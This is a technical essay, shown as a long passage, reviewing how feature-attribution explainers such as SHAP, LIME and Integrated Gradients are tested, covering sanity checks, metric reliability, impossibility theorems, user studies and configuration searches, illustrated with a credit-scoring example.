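| | L2X | 13.0% | 31.6% |
| Palate | LIME | 2.9% | 13.9% |
| | SHAP | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| | L2X | 12.8% | 29.8% |

L2X is a trained explainer that selects a fixed number of words. It did worse than SHAP throughout, although the test is better suited to the kind of explanation L2X gives. Camburu and colleagues suspect the fixed number caused this, since users rarely know how many words a model relied on.

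In one palate review, the only clearly relevant word was "gorgeous", but LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest. A person judging the explanations by plausibility could easily have accepted "mouthfeel" as a reason for a palate rating.

Camburu and colleagues present the test as necessary but not sufficient, because they don't know how the selected words should rank against one another. The test also covers only the 12% or so to 23% of reviews that passed both filters. All of those reviews contain a word with a large effect of its own, which may make them easier to explain.

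Their guarantee is also incomplete, because the filter shows that removing all the unselected words together changes nothing, but removing just one of them might still matter. Suppose the selector picks "good" unless exactly one of two other words is present. It picks "good" from the full review, which contains both words, and from "good" alone, so the review passes the filter, but deleting one of the two words would change the selection. SHAP and LIME examine many partly deleted reviews, so they could be right to credit such a word. Some of the counted errors may therefore not be errors, though nobody has shown that this happens often in the beer reviews. Testers could check by also deleting the unselected words one at a time and in random groups.

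### Randomising the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs no reference explanation. As Picard and colleagues describe it, the tester either replaces the network's learned weights with random ones in stages or trains a network on random labels, which teach it nothing about the classes. If the explainer's maps stay the same, they reflect the image and not what the network learned. Tan, Wang and colleagues report that many methods failed by producing identical attributions for randomised models (*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, 2025).

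An edge detector is the clearest example of what the check should catch. It doesn't use the network at all, but Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that its output looks much like the output of several real explainers.

An explainer passes as long as its attribution changes when the model does. One that calculated the Shapley values and then reversed every sign would pass, even though it would show the applicant's delinquency as counting in her favour. Fresz and colleagues likewise say that a pass is not enough to justify full trust, while a failure reveals problematic behaviour.

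A correct attribution method can appear to fail a randomization test. Suppose a customer's only adverse factor is a past delinquency. Her correct Shapley vector has one non-zero number, both before and after the tester replaces the credit formula's coefficients with random ones. If the sign didn't change, a chart that rescales the largest attribution to 1 would look the same for both models. Comparing unscaled attributions over many customers would avoid this. Fresz and colleagues also mention a criticism that sanity checks designed without a particular task in mind may introduce a selection bias.

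### Explanatory inversion

Tan and colleagues study a different fault they call explanatory inversion, in which the attribution follows the model's output instead of the way the inputs produced it. An explainer might highlight a feature just because it rises and falls with the prediction. To test for this, they train a model and then add a feature to the test data that is correlated with the model's output. For images of shapes, they put a bright pixel in the top-left corner of every image from one class. Several explainers gave importance to the pixel, and Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are among the methods prone to inversion.

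Their score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}} .$$

$R$ measures how closely changes in a feature's attribution correlate with changes in the output when the tester alters that feature. $F$ is the average effect of removing a feature, weighted by the attributions.

$R$ penalises correct attributions. If a feature adds 3 points per unit, reducing it by half a unit lowers both its correct attribution and the output by 1.5. The correlation is 1, so the correct attribution scores at least 0.71 whatever the value of $F$. The paper's formula also treats a high $R$ as bad, while one passage associates a high $R$ with less inversion. If a model spreads its evidence over ten features, each of which changes the probability by 0.1, no attribution can have an $F$ above 0.1. The formal definition makes inversion smallest when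 an attribution doesn't depend on the output, so an edge detector would count as free of inversion.

Tan and colleagues also propose a remedy that alters the inputs slightly without changing the prediction and checks how much the attributions move. It reduced inversion by an average of 1.8% on their synthetic data. Given the problems with the score, it is hard to know whether this small reduction improved the attributions.

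The added feature is more useful than the score. Tan and colleagues argue that a model cannot rely on a feature that had no predictive value in training, but a network trained on images without a bright pixel in the corner may still react to one. The tester should therefore first change the pixel and check whether the output changes. If it stays the same, both on the full image and with parts of the image removed, any importance given to the pixel is a mistake.

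### Testing the metrics

A metric for a particular claim should rate an attribution that satisfies the claim above both a random attribution and a deliberately damaged copy. Suppose the claim is again that correcting one entry will lower the applicant's score by the stated amount. The correct vector is then (4, 4, 3, 2.5). Shuffling its values gives a random attribution, and reversing all its signs gives a damaged copy.

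| Metric | Correct | Shuffled (average) | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one factor at a time (lower is better) | 0 | 0.84 | 47.25 |
| Mean of deletion curve (lower is better) | 4.6 | 4.08 | 4.1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, two factors at a time (higher is better) | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |

Of the three metrics, only infidelity passes. The other two, though calculated correctly, give better scores to both the shuffled and the damaged vector than to the correct one. As Shanklin and colleagues argue, such metrics can disagree because they assess different claims. The exercise shows which metrics suit the claim being tested, and a tester can run it on any small model before using a metric on a large one.

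The correct attribution for a real network is unknown, but a tester can still check whether a metric gives consistent results. Tomsett and colleagues did this with a convolutional network that classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. They scored four explainers and an edge detector on 10,000 test images and checked whether each metric ranked these five methods in the same order from image to image. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

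| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, explainers only | Random colours, explainers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after removing the 100 most relevant pixels in turn | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Fall after removing the 100 least relevant pixels in turn | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation, one pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is that high partly because this metric consistently ranked the edge detector low. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is because edge maps assign little relevance to large blocks of colour, where replacing pixels with the mean removes little information. A metric that scores edge maps well for this reason can't distinguish an explainer from a method that ignores the model.

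Alpha may be low either because the metric is noisy or because different explainers are better for different images. In both cases, an average over thousands of images is a poor guide to which explainer is best for one image. A developer choosing a default explainer can still use a precise average, but an applicant's lawyer disputing one decision needs evidence about that decision.

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics with one another across images. The faithfulness correlation agreed only weakly with the test that removes the most relevant pixels first (correlations of 0.00 to 0.34). That test and the one that removes the least relevant pixels first correlated at up to 0.77, for SHAP, but this doesn't necessarily mean they agree. A large fall in the network's confidence is good when the most relevant pixels go first and bad when the least relevant do. If the correlation uses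 the raw scores, SHAP therefore tended to do well on one test for images where it did badly on the other, probably because the network's confidence drops easily for some images whichever pixels go first.

They tested one network and say their results show what can go wrong, not how metrics behave in general. A later paper, *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), changes how the network is trained so that the rankings agree better across images. This helps only if the developer deploys the network trained this way.

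Other researchers test metrics on models with known explanations. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applies four metrics to a decision tree, for which a perfect explanation is available, so the error should be zero on every metric. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite this study and MetaQuantus, a 2023 framework for evaluating metrics, and say such studies consistently show that many popular metrics are unreliable and unstable across settings.

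Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is better than choosing the most flattering one, but a majority vote would be a mistake, because in the credit example two of the three metrics give the damaged vector the better score.

### From the test model to the deployed model

Suppose a bank tests single removal on the simplified score $3C + 2.5D$. The attributions sum exactly to the total, as Shapley values do. The bank then uses single removal on the full credit model, where the term $4AB$ makes the attributions exceed the total by 4. Interactions cause this error, and the simplified score has none, so the test was sound but could not reveal the problem. Success on a test model supports a claim about a deployed network only if the test model shares the network's properties that can make the explainer fail.

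Camburu and colleagues raise this concern about both simple models and synthetic tasks. Even a large network may learn a simple function if the task allows it, and simple functions are easier to explain. Tomsett and colleagues ran into this problem when they first tried to create reference maps from rule-based images like those in tests of human visual reasoning. This approach limited them to very simple models, and the results were not indicative of what they found with more complex ones.

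Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that does badly on additive models should not be expected to do well on typical neural networks, which have more interactions. This is reasonable when the failure comes from something the deployed network shares, such as interactions that the explainer can't approximate, but weaker when it comes from the test's settings. In the time-series experiment by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, SHAP's overlap with the reference was only 0.007. They suggest that this was because SHAP treated each moment as an independent feature, and because they used a small background dataset to save computation. Grouping the moments into longer segments could give a different result.

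A bank can make its test more relevant by keeping as much of the real setting as it can. It could take its customer records, with their correlations, replace the recorded outcomes with ones generated from a known formula, and train its usual type of network on them. It would then need to check that the network had learned the formula, at least on records like those it will be used on, because otherwise the formula wouldn't describe the network being explained. The bank could add interactions or near-duplicate columns one at a time to find when its explainer starts to fail. It could then look for the same conditions in the deployed network, for instance by changing pairs of entries and checking whether their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

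## Testing an attribution by the task it serves

A tester can answer many of the questions people bring to an attribution by running the deployed model, without building a test model whose answer is known in advance. If a borrower wants to know whether a larger income would raise or lower her score, the tester can enter a larger income and compare the scores. The tester can then check whether a person who saw only the attribution would have answered correctly. This check needs no reference explanation because it compares the person's answer with the model's output.

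| Use | Question | How the tester finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse (advice on changing a decision) | Should this feature go up or down? | Change it each way and compare the outputs |
| Finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray | Does the output depend on this feature? | Vary the feature and see whether the output changes |
| Anticipating decisions | What will the model output for this case? | Run the model on the case |

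The same attribution can pass one of these tests and fail another. The refused applicant's Shapley vector correctly shows that her score depends on all four factors, but the entry with the largest Shapley value isn't the one whose correction would help her most.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat such questions as hypothesis tests. A user must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves as one feature moves within a set distance of its current value, for example that the output rises or that it falls. She sees only the attribution and can use any rule to turn it into an answer. Specificity is her lowest probability of being right across all models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the same quantity for the second.

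A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each. If she always gives the second answer, she scores 0 and 1. Guessing therefore gives a total of 1, and the main theorem states that a user of any complete and linear attribution method can't exceed it:

$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1 .$$

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

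A complete attribution can fail to show how a model responds to a change in its input, even when the model has only one feature. Let $f(x) = c\,x(1-x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of $x = 1$. The output is 0 at both points, so every complete method must give the feature an attribution of 0, whatever $c$ is. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $-c$. If $c = 4$, raising the feature to 1.1 lowers the output to −0.44. If $c = -4$, the same change raises it to 0.44, and if $c = 0$, the feature has no effect. The attribution is the same for all three models, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

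In the credit model, the problem was that methods divided an interaction in different ways. Here there is only one feature, so there is no interaction to divide. The attribution correctly gives the difference between two distant points, but the user wants to know the slope at one of them.

A baseline of 1/2 would help here, because it gives an attribution of $-c/4$, which has the same sign as the slope. But we can rely on that only because we already know the formula apart from $c$. The theorem concerns model classes rich enough that no baseline lying at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about is reliable. The class must contain models that behave in either of the two ways near $x$ and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition because they compute piecewise linear functions.

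The proof changes models only far from $x$. Suppose one model's output falls by 4 per unit of the feature near $x$ and another's rises by 4. We can change each model farther from $x$ until its average output over the baseline is 3 below its output at $x$. The feature then has an attribution of 3 in both models. We could have chosen any other number, so an attribution is compatible with every local behaviour.

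Bilodeau and colleagues give a clinical example of the error, a study of cancer-trial eligibility rules that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem is proved for continuous features, and a rule is either on or off, but the inference is also unsafe for binary features. In the model $A - 2AB$, when both factors are present and the baseline has neither, A has a Shapley value of 0, yet removing it raises the score by 1. The study's conclusion may still have been right, but near-zero Shapley values were not enough to establish it.

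### How often the failure happens

A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate an average for models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report a chance of between 25% and 50% that the attribution and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs. Their stated condition, that $X^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline, does not guarantee this range. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline point of 0.8, the signs differ only when $a$ is between 0.50 and 0.56, which happens about 2% of the time. The range is correct if the baseline values also average zero.

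They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example and moved one feature across a band extending 10% of its range in each direction. In the recourse task, the right answer was "up" if the average output was higher in the upper half of the band. In the spurious-feature task, a feature counted as influential if the output varied more when that feature moved than it did for 80% of comparable changes.

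SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables were simpler, so local slopes described them over a wider range.

The recourse results partly reflect the experiment's assumption that a large positive attribution means raising the feature raises the output. This assumption fails even for a linear model with a positive coefficient, because SHAP gives a feature with a below-average value a negative attribution, although raising it would raise the output. Integrated Gradients does the same when the baseline is the average, which was one of the two baselines in the experiments. The other baseline set every feature to its minimum, so no customer's values could fall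 below it, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with that one.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who have read attributions by their sign, so the experiments test a mistake people make. A more careful user, who divided each attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline, might have got better results on these datasets. The theorem would still apply, because it covers every rule for reading the attribution.

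### Asking the model directly

If the tester can find the right answer by running the model, the user often can too. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this where no attribution method is known to be reliable for the task. To find out whether a model depends on a feature, the user tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ and concludes that it does if the output changes. She never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, and by no more than $L$ per unit of the feature, they give her chance of noticing as

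$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n} .$$

If the output changes by 1% within a 5% change in the feature, and $L = 1$, five queries give a 92% chance of finding the change. The formula seems to assume that the change isn't confined to the very end of the range. If it is, each query is half as likely to find it, and she needs eleven queries for a chance above 90%.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries, because a random query has to fall in the right range for all ten at once. The user also needs a value for $L$, which she may not know for a large network.

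Attributions can take just as much computation, however. The SHAP settings in these experiments combined 500 feature subsets with 100 background records, or up to 50,000 model evaluations for one vector. Answering the recourse question correctly took 20 evaluations per feature. For the refused applicant, four queries beyond her original score would show the effect of correcting each entry. An attribution is more useful when there are too many features to query separately and it can narrow the search, or when the user has no access to the model.

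### Where attributions remain informative

The theorem does not apply when the user knows enough about the model. If she knows it is linear, for example, she can recover a feature's coefficient by dividing its SHAP or Integrated Gradients attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline. The theorem also doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient identifies sensitivity perfectly for small enough changes, though how small depends on the model. The theorem also doesn't rule out using Shapley values to divide the gap between an applicant and a reference customer, because that task concerns the two endpoints and not the model's behaviour around one of them.

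Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally what an explanation adds to what we already know. They start with all the functions the model might be, given its output for one input, and keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the original set, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly accurate but uninformative, because it rules out no functions.

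By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any bounded differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The function $2x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ shows why the gradient fails. Its graph is almost a straight line, and raising $x$ by 1 always raises the output by about 2. But its slope varies between −8 and 12, depending on where in a tiny ripple the input falls.

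This is consistent with the result in the gradient's favour. The gradient gives the right answer for a change much smaller than the ripple, whereas Günther and colleagues ask whether it reveals anything about the function as a whole. An explanation they classify as uninformative can still be useful to someone who cares only about tiny changes.

Their positive results suggest that a developer could publish facts about the model beside an attribution to make it informative. Gradients become informative when the model's slope and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. A developer can also state that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input instead of at a single point. An auditor with access to the model could check this by querying the model there. Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations without such additions would be appropriate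 under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation.

### Rankings that change with retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, preprint, May 2026) has a similar title but a different subject. It argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. As the paper uses the terms, a ranking is faithful if it follows a given model's attribution values, whether or not those values describe the model well. It is stable if it is the same for every model that retraining might produce, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions summing to a total.

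The proof assumes that retraining can produce two models in which a pair of correlated features rank in opposite orders. For example, one version of the credit model might use the bank's delinquency record C, and another the credit bureau's identical copy C′. An attribution can be right about each version separately, but no single ranking can agree with both. The theorem is sound but follows almost immediately from its assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

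Their predictions about the size of the problem call for more caution. For boosted trees, their formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the dominant one will be used 5.26 times as often as the other. In their own experiments, the ratio was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth. They checked the proofs by computer, but this doesn't verify the assumptions about training. They also say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong, since SHAP has both.

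Their remedy is to average the importance scores of many retrained models and report ties between interchangeable features. This suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements such models tend to rely on, but not the refused applicant. The bank used one particular model to refuse her, and an average over 25 others could give weight to a factor that model doesn't use.

### Teaching a student model

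People also use explanations to learn to predict a model's behavior when no explanation is available. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) turns this use into an automatic test. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model, with or without explanations of the teacher's predictions. The explainer's score is how much more often the student agrees with the teacher on new inputs when it has been trained with explanations.

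The student sees explanations only during training. If it also saw them during the test, an explainer could encode the teacher's output in its choice of highlighted words. It might highlight the start of a review when the output is positive and the next few words when it is negative. The student could then match the teacher every time without using the content of the review. Pruthi and colleagues included this trick as a control, and it gave the student no advantage. They also limited explanations to highlighted words, because an explanation that listed all of the teacher's weights would otherwise score highest.

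The teacher was a BERT language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each of seven attribution methods highlighted the top 10% of the words. Some students learned to predict both the teacher's output and the highlighted words, while others learned to direct their attention to the highlighted words. The table gives the percentage agreement for one student, a small recurrent network.

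| Explanations in training | Predicting the highlights (4,000 reviews) | Guided attention (2,000 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 79.7 |
| Gradient × input | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| LIME | 84.3 | 80.3 |
| Gradient size | 84.1 | 80.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 84.0 | 81.2 |
| Layer conductance | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| Attention | 84.7 | 82.6 |

Across all students, the teacher's own attention weights did best, followed by Integrated Gradients, while LIME and the gradient methods helped least. Attention-based explanations also did well with students that had no attention mechanism, which suggests that guided attention was not the only reason for their success. The rankings were nearly the same when Pruthi and colleagues changed a student's settings (an average rank correlation of 0.95), but differed more across kinds of student and ways of learning (0.52). They therefore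 recommend averaging over several students.

LIME's ranking depended heavily on the choice of test. It came first on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness but was among the least useful methods to students. Pruthi and colleagues attribute its success on those two measures to the way LIME learns from partly deleted sentences, which resemble the altered inputs in the tests. The average rank correlation between the student test and the two removal measures was 0.39.

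A high student score doesn't prove faithfulness either. The teacher classified 93.5% of reviews correctly, so an explainer that highlighted words like "boring" and "superb" would help a student agree with the teacher even if the teacher relied on something else. The test would be more demanding if it scored only reviews the teacher got wrong, or used a teacher with a known quirk. Pruthi and colleagues also suggest training explainers to improve the student's score, which would make this weakness matter more.

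### People who use attributions

Replacing the student model with people gave no clear result. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with the teacher's predictions and highlighted words, then asked them to predict the teacher's output for 20 more without highlights. Half of the reviews were ones the teacher had misclassified, so that workers couldn't succeed just by judging the review. Workers who had seen random highlights were right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With about ten people per group, the study could have been too small to detect a useful effect.

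*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reviews earlier studies that were also discouraging. In one, explanations made it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes, which is what someone debugging a model most needs to do. In another, local explanations made people's decisions worse. Rawshan and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly guessed at the reasons, so they asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five features.

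Every participant who saw signed attributions ended up adding the bars, often looking only at the longest ones, and choosing the class with the larger total. This works very well because of completeness. The refused applicant's Shapley values add up to 9.5, so anyone who knows that the bank approves scores of 4 or less can predict the refusal without learning anything about how the model treats delinquency. This is a milder form of the leak that Pruthi and colleagues prevented. A study has to hide the attributions during the test to find out whether people have learned how the model works.

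When the bars showed importance but not direction, participants used several strategies. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the important features. Others looked for patterns in the importance scores alone and ignored the feature values, which Rawshan and colleagues consider a flawed strategy. One participant eventually gave up on the explanations because predictions based on them were sometimes wrong. An attribution can therefore fail because of how people read it, even if its numbers are correct.

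*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent study of decisions, is in fraud detection. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from four public datasets and a company's real transactions. Participants saw a model's score with a bar chart of attributions and written reasons based on them, and decided whether each case was risky. The study compared a control condition without explanations to eight versions of Shapley values that differed in how they replaced absent features.

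None of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. Standard measures, including deletion scores and the number of features an attribution concentrated on, did not predict whether people found an explanation clear or useful. A bank that chose its explainer by deletion score would therefore have little reason to expect its analysts to make better decisions.

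Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, interpret the extra confidence as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The worry is reasonable, but analysts can become more confident without relying more on the model. Stronger evidence would be analysts following the model's wrong scores more often when they see an explanation. The lack of improvement also doesn't rule out a small benefit, since there were only about 400 reviews per condition on average.

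The attributions may still have been faithful despite this result. An accurate attribution for a wrong score shows the analyst what the model relied on, but she still has to recognise that it was a bad reason. If she lacks the knowledge or time, even a perfect attribution won't improve her decision. A study can separate these causes by adding a group that sees random attributions in the same display. If real and random attributions raise confidence equally, the display caused the increase.

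Some studies do find an effect on accuracy. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which proposes a new unit of attribution for image models, reports that the choice of explanation method affected the accuracy of 42 participants (F = 4.4, p < 0.01) but not how long they took. The participants also strongly preferred the paper's own method. The accuracy result is evidence that explanations of images can differ in usefulness, but it doesn't show that people did better than they would have with no explanation. An independent replication would also be more persuasive than a test by the method's developers.

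### Predicting what people prefer

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers train a model to stand in for the users. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, PASTA, in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They collected 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators of explanations that 20 methods produced for image classifiers. The annotators judged, for example, whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. The researchers then trained a network to predict these ratings from the image, the heatmap laid over it and the class label.

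Unlike the tasks above, these questions have no right answer that a tester could find by running the classifier. Asking whether the explanation matches the annotator's own is close to a definition of plausibility. The predictor also doesn't receive the classifier, so it has the same weakness as human annotations used as a reference. A high score predicts, at most, that people will like an explanation.

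It is imprecise even as a substitute for annotators. For the question about the annotator's own explanation, the predicted ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the most common human rating, compared with 0.84 for a single annotator. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the annotator's own rating was one of the five that determined the most common one.

Kazmierczak and colleagues used the predictor to choose the best-liked explanation for each image. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. They conclude that choosing by preference need not reduce faithfulness. The data are consistent with that, but both values are close to zero, so there was little faithfulness to lose.

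Kazmierczak and colleagues then used the predictor to adjust an explainer called RISE, which covers images with random masks and scores each mask by the class probability that remains. On one photograph, optimising only for the predicted rating raised it from 4.13 to 4.32, but the faithfulness correlation fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap highlighted new areas and left out others, and they warn that optimising an explainer this way neglects the model's true behaviour. On a second image, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and the faithfulness correlation barely changed, from 0.069 to 0.067. Because the predicted rating rose both times, it could not be used to tell that only the first explanation had become much less faithful.

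## Choosing, tuning and combining attribution methods

A developer whose attributions score badly can often improve the scores without changing the model or training a new explainer. She can switch methods, choose another baseline, draw more samples, smooth the result, group features, or average several attributions, and software can search through these options automatically. Some options make the calculation more accurate, but others change what the attributions measure, and the score may improve only for that reason.

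### Settings that change accuracy and settings that change meaning

Integrated Gradients approximates an integral by averaging gradients at $n$ points between the baseline and the input, so its accuracy depends on the number of points, or steps. In the credit model, the gradient for short history (A) is $4\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and the exact integral is 2. If the points are evenly spaced and the last one is the applicant's own record, A's approximate attribution is $2(n+1)/n$, which is 4 with one step, 2.2 with ten and 2.01 with 200. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explainers for document-reading models, uses 200 steps for every task.

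A developer should increase $n$ until the attributions stop changing and add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, rather than choose $n$ by its test score. A search that minimised infidelity on single removals would select one step, because one step reproduces the single-removal vector, even though it gives the worst estimate of the integral. The benefit of adding steps can level off quickly. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested a related method that attributes language models' outputs to their internal components. Its average score over twelve combinations of task and model rose from 0.29 to 0.47 with ten steps and was 0.46 with thirty.

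The choice of baseline changes what an attribution means. For example, if the baseline customer has a short history, high utilisation (B) is credited with the whole joint effect of 4. Smoothing also changes the meaning, because SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which gives the slope of a blurred version of the model. For the rippled function $2x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, averaging over normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a slope of almost exactly 2 everywhere. That slope is useful to someone who will raise $x$ by 1 but misleading to someone interested in tiny changes.

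Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution: how it treats absent features, its baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing relevance back through a network. A search that varies any of these choices compares estimates of different quantities as well as better and worse estimates of the same quantity.

### How to run a search

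1. Write down the claim and its test, including the perturbations, the replacement values and the score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, warns that results also depend on whether the tester measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one.
2. List the methods and settings that the search may try. Include the default, and leave out settings that would change the claim.
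3. Divide the inputs into one set for searching and another for confirmation.
4. Search on the first set and choose one configuration.
5. Compare that configuration with the default on the second set. Use the original test and at least one that played no part in the search.

The second set is necessary because the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If 35 configurations were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the top-scoring one would look, on average, about two standard errors better than it was.

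The developer should also decide in advance which features to test. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered GPT-2 at every word position, SHAP's importance correlation for the neural network was 0.210. It rose to 0.471 for a top-ranked set of 20 features and fell to −0.298 for a random set of 20. Anyone who picked the features after seeing these results could report either success or failure.

### An automated search for fact-checkers

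*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for an attribution method and its settings in a fact-checking task. A language model compares a social media post with claims that fact-checkers have already examined to find the closest in meaning. The attribution shows which words made the post and the claim similar. The search covers eleven methods and some of their settings, such as whether occlusion hides three or five neighbouring word pieces at a time.

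Half of the score measures faithfulness, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency for rationales of several sizes. The other half measures plausibility, as agreement with words that human annotators marked to explain the match. Five annotators took part, and 512 pairs of posts and claims remained after the researchers discarded those without a majority view. These are six of the eleven results:

| Explainer | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Mean of the two |
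|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.675 | 0.963 | 0.819 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.627 | 0.967 | 0.797 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.621 | 0.966 | 0.794 |
| LIME | 0.599 | 0.962 | 0.781 |
| Input × gradient | 0.497 | 0.935 | 0.716 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.354 | 0.927 | 0.641 |

Kriš and colleagues recommend occlusion for this task. Across all eleven methods, faithfulness varies by only 0.04 and plausibility by 0.32, so plausibility almost entirely determines the choice when the two are weighted equally. Gradient SHAP has the highest faithfulness but would overtake occlusion only if faithfulness had more than about 92% of the weight. Occlusion would still be narrowly ahead if both measures were rescaled to the same range, so the recommendation is reasonable for someone who values both equally.

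Whether faithfulness and plausibility should count equally depends on the use. Highlights that match human judgement help a fact-checker find the relevant sentence in a long post, but they are much less useful to a developer looking for faults. For example, one annotated post contains text from a screenshot, including the time and the words "Twitter for iPhone". If that text influenced the match, a faithful attribution would highlight it and be less plausible as a result.

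It is unclear how much tuning helps, because Kriš and colleagues describe no held-out set and don't compare the chosen settings with the defaults. Their searches also produced different winners. When they combined faithfulness and plausibility into a single score, all three search algorithms selected saliency, at about 0.78. When they treated the two measures as separate objectives, an exhaustive search selected occlusion, with 0.957 for faithfulness and 0.646 for plausibility. Those average 0.80, so the exhaustive search on the single score should also have selected occlusion, if both runs scored the same configurations in the same way. Kriš and colleagues don't explain the difference.

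The time saving is clearer. For the single score, an adaptive search took 0.38 hours and 14 trials to reach the same result, while exhaustive search took 1.11 hours and 35 trials.

### Blending two attributions

A developer who can't decide between methods may average them. The result depends on which methods they include, so even an equal average isn't neutral. For short history in the credit model, averaging Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and single removal gives 2.67. The average rises to 3.33 if the plain gradient, which agrees with single removal, replaces Integrated Gradients, which agrees with Shapley.

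Agreement between similar methods adds little evidence that their attributions are correct. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found rank correlations above 0.91 between Integrated Gradients and a similar method, DeepLIFT, when both explained the same network with the same rule for choosing a baseline. The paper treats this as a sign of a consistent set-up, not as an independent check. On one of the same datasets, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137 for a single network.

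The developer can choose the weights that minimise infidelity instead of weighting methods equally. Suppose the bank gives weight $w$ to the applicant's Shapley vector and $1-w$ to her single-removal vector. The two vectors differ only on A and B, which each get $4-2w$ in the combined vector.

The test removes A alone, B alone or both, equally often. The score falls by 4 every time. The blend predicts a fall of $4-2w$ when one factor goes and $8-4w$ when both go, so its errors are $2w$ and $4(1-w)$ in size, and

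$$\mathrm{INFD}(w) = \frac{8w^2 + 16(1-w)^2}{3}.$$

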